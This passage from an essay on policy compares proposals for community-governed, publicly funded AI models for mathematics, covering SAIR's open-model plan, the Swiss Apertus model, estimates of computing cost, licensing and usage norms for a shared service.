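Terence Tao's Foundation for Science and AI Research (SAIR) has a more practical plan. In *Open Models for Mathematics*, the foundation invites mathematicians to help build models with open weights, open code and documented training data. The community would set priorities under public rules, and industry partners would supply computing. The first models would help with everyday work, such as checking references, understanding difficult arguments and formalizing proofs. The invitation gives no budget or date. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites another SAIR project, Open Math OS.

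*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) dates SAIR's initiative to 18 September and mentions that Dimitris Koukoulopoulos called for a publicly funded "CERN for AI-assisted science" the day before. CERN is a physics laboratory that many European states fund jointly. Koukoulopoulos did not want a handful of private companies to control basic research tools.

The Harvard summit in October had a working group on open-source tools. Harvard CMSA published the summit's ten top recommendations, which do not include a shared model. The closest is a request for shared resources for large collaborations. Others support ways of contributing to mathematics without AI, and partnerships with industry and government if mathematicians guide them.

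| Proposal | Who would govern it | Who would pay | Rule for unpublished work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Universal Machine | Mathematicians, through a body such as the International Mathematical Union | States, universities and philanthropists | Explicit consent before it enters the shared system | Speculative proposal without a budget |
| SAIR's open models | The mathematical community, under public rules | Industry partners for computing, and other supporters | Explicit consent, on terms agreed in advance | Invitation to take part |
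| Public computing in the Leiden Declaration | No body named | Governments | None in this recommendation | Request to policymakers |
| Harvard summit's top recommendations | Mathematicians, with no single body named | Universities, industry and government agencies | None among the ten | Published recommendations |

Requiring consent would address Buckmaster's worry that a company might train on his drafts. But consent would be hard to withdraw. If the laboratory trained on an unpublished argument and released the weights, it could not remove the argument from other people's copies. Researchers would be wise to offer only work they are ready to make public.

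The proposals also differ over commercial use. Commelin and colleagues want licences that protect formal libraries from unrestricted commercial use without credit. SAIR suggests permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which would allow OpenAI to build SAIR's tools into a closed model and share only the required notices. Stricter terms would be fairer to contributors but would probably discourage some of the industry partners that SAIR relies on for computing.

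### What public money has bought so far

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre devoted over 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to Apertus and some more specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees the two institutes, also contributed. If a GPU-hour costs $2 to rent, the computing was worth about $20 million. That is more than twice the $9.2 million that the AI for Math Fund offered for research, tools and datasets when it invited applications (Constantin 2024, *AI for Math Fund announcement*). States can afford more. For example, NL Times reports that the Netherlands plans a €200 million computing centre in Groningen with about 2,500 graphics processors. It could supply 10 million GPU-hours in five and a half months.

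People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. But some early users called it "unusable", and the current version, Apertus 1.5, still has weaknesses on key tasks. It came out on 24 July, when CSCS (2026) described it as a step towards a public alternative to commercial models. Apertus 1.5 added reasoning and a longer context, so it can take in more text at once, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The model's full openness has attracted some users. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo, which published Ibrahim's article, that his organisation chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

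A shortage of computing only partly explains why Apertus is weaker than Kimi K3. The Swiss team trained the first version's largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate this took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about two-thirds of the lowest estimate for Kimi K3. Moonshot probably gained more from its training methods, from data it did not have to publish and perhaps from Claude's answers. Apertus is at least cheaper to run. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of Kimi K3.

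A mathematical institution could save most of the training cost by starting from Kimi K3. Training it once on a set of proofs as large as Pythagoras-Prover's would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, assuming each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The resulting model would probably be much better at mathematics than Apertus. But SAIR could not keep its promise to document the training data, because only Moonshot knows what data K3 was trained on. The model might also remain far behind closed models, as the system built on K3 was in the First Proof test.

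For everyday work, the adapted Kimi seems the better choice, because someone checking a lemma needs a correct answer more than a list of training documents. A fully open model would be more useful for studying whether AI systems have new ideas or repeat old ones, and that model could be fairly small.

### Sharing the computing

Running a model for everyone could easily cost more than adapting it. If the Groningen centre used all its processors to run Kimi K3 for mathematicians, it would produce about 720 billion tokens a year at the speed one user reported for 16 processors. That is about 90 million tokens for each of the nearly 8,000 people who signed the medallists' statement, enough for about three efforts like Claude's second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. A professionally run service should be several times faster, but it would also have to serve mathematicians who had not signed.

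Equal budgets suit everyday work better than the largest problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would have used up the annual budgets of more than 1,400 of these users. A team could attempt something similar only by persuading many colleagues to contribute. This would slow the team down but give mathematicians a say, which they have never had at OpenAI, in which famous problems AI is used to attack.

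Mathematicians could not build a competitor to OpenAI's general models by themselves. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the European think tank CFG, estimates that a general AI laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. But mathematicians might get a share of such a programme. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, cites meeting notes recording that Japan joined the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. Mathematicians would also have allies outside the field. Participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) proposed shared computing and a "public option" for AI systems.

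Mathematicians who lack a strong model of their own can share the software used around one. Jiang and colleagues, at UCLA and a US national laboratory, have published repositories for a community platform and a harness. Their First Proof results still depended on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could withdraw.

### Whether mathematicians want more theorems

Some mathematicians would object to a shared model even if it worked well. The Association for Human Mathematics did not want OpenAI's October results, and a free model could help thousands of people produce more like them. Tao and the other medallists also fear that AI will use up good problems. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in September, Tao warned that researchers might stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour could set off a huge AI effort.

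SAIR's plan partly answers this by starting with tools for understanding and checking. But a model that formalizes proofs well can often find them too, and SAIR could not control what people did with the weights. Runge suggests that mathematicians could limit the machine's budget to prevent excessively long searches. He would also measure progress separately from publications, which would mainly help people understand mathematics. Authors might then have less reason to publish results that nobody reads.

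In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians can live with abundant results if they give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They want the profession to value deep understanding, judgment and communication, and propose research laboratories where people think together and carefully check what AI produces. They also respect colleagues who refuse to use AI. Changing the culture is a reasonable long-term aim, but it does not help a student who needs an unsolved thesis problem this year.

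Hofer replies to objectors that refusing to take part will not stop mathematical AI and will leave companies and governments to decide what it is for. An anonymous reader answers that private investors in AI already have too much influence over mathematics, and that academics could campaign for a moratorium backed by treaties with Russia and China. Until such a treaty exists, Hofer's point is hard to dispute for famous problems, since OpenAI released 372 results without help from a community model. A weaker shared model would probably add few such results, but it might solve many easier problems, which are the ones students need most.

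### Conditions for using a shared model

A shared service could require users to accept certain norms before they get an account. They might agree to disclose the model's role in their papers, publish the prompts behind any new theorem and let the service count their attempts. The service could check these promises against its own logs, which a journal cannot do. It could also report failures that individuals would never mention, such as 300 failed attempts at a problem before one user solved it. It should publish such counts only after someone has announced a solution, to avoid starting the kind of rumour that worries Tao.

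These conditions would not bind people who downloaded the weights and ran them elsewhere. A disclosure rule in the licence would be hard to enforce and would conflict with the permissive licences that SAIR prefers. The institution could delay publishing the weights, but that would make the model less open without stopping people from using Kimi K3. The institution therefore has to attach the conditions to free computing and other services that people do not get by downloading the weights.

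Free computing would appeal most to students and to mathematicians at universities with little money. OpenAI's staff do not need it, and a hobbyist who dislikes the conditions could buy access to GPT-6 Astra, which is cheap enough that even a poorly funded mathematician might prefer to pay for it. Free computing would become much more attractive if closed models became expensive or the US government restricted what their customers could do. Even then, most of the people who accepted the conditions would probably be academics, whom journals and hiring committees can already influence. A shared model would make it easier to check whether they follow the norms, but it would extend those norms to few new people.
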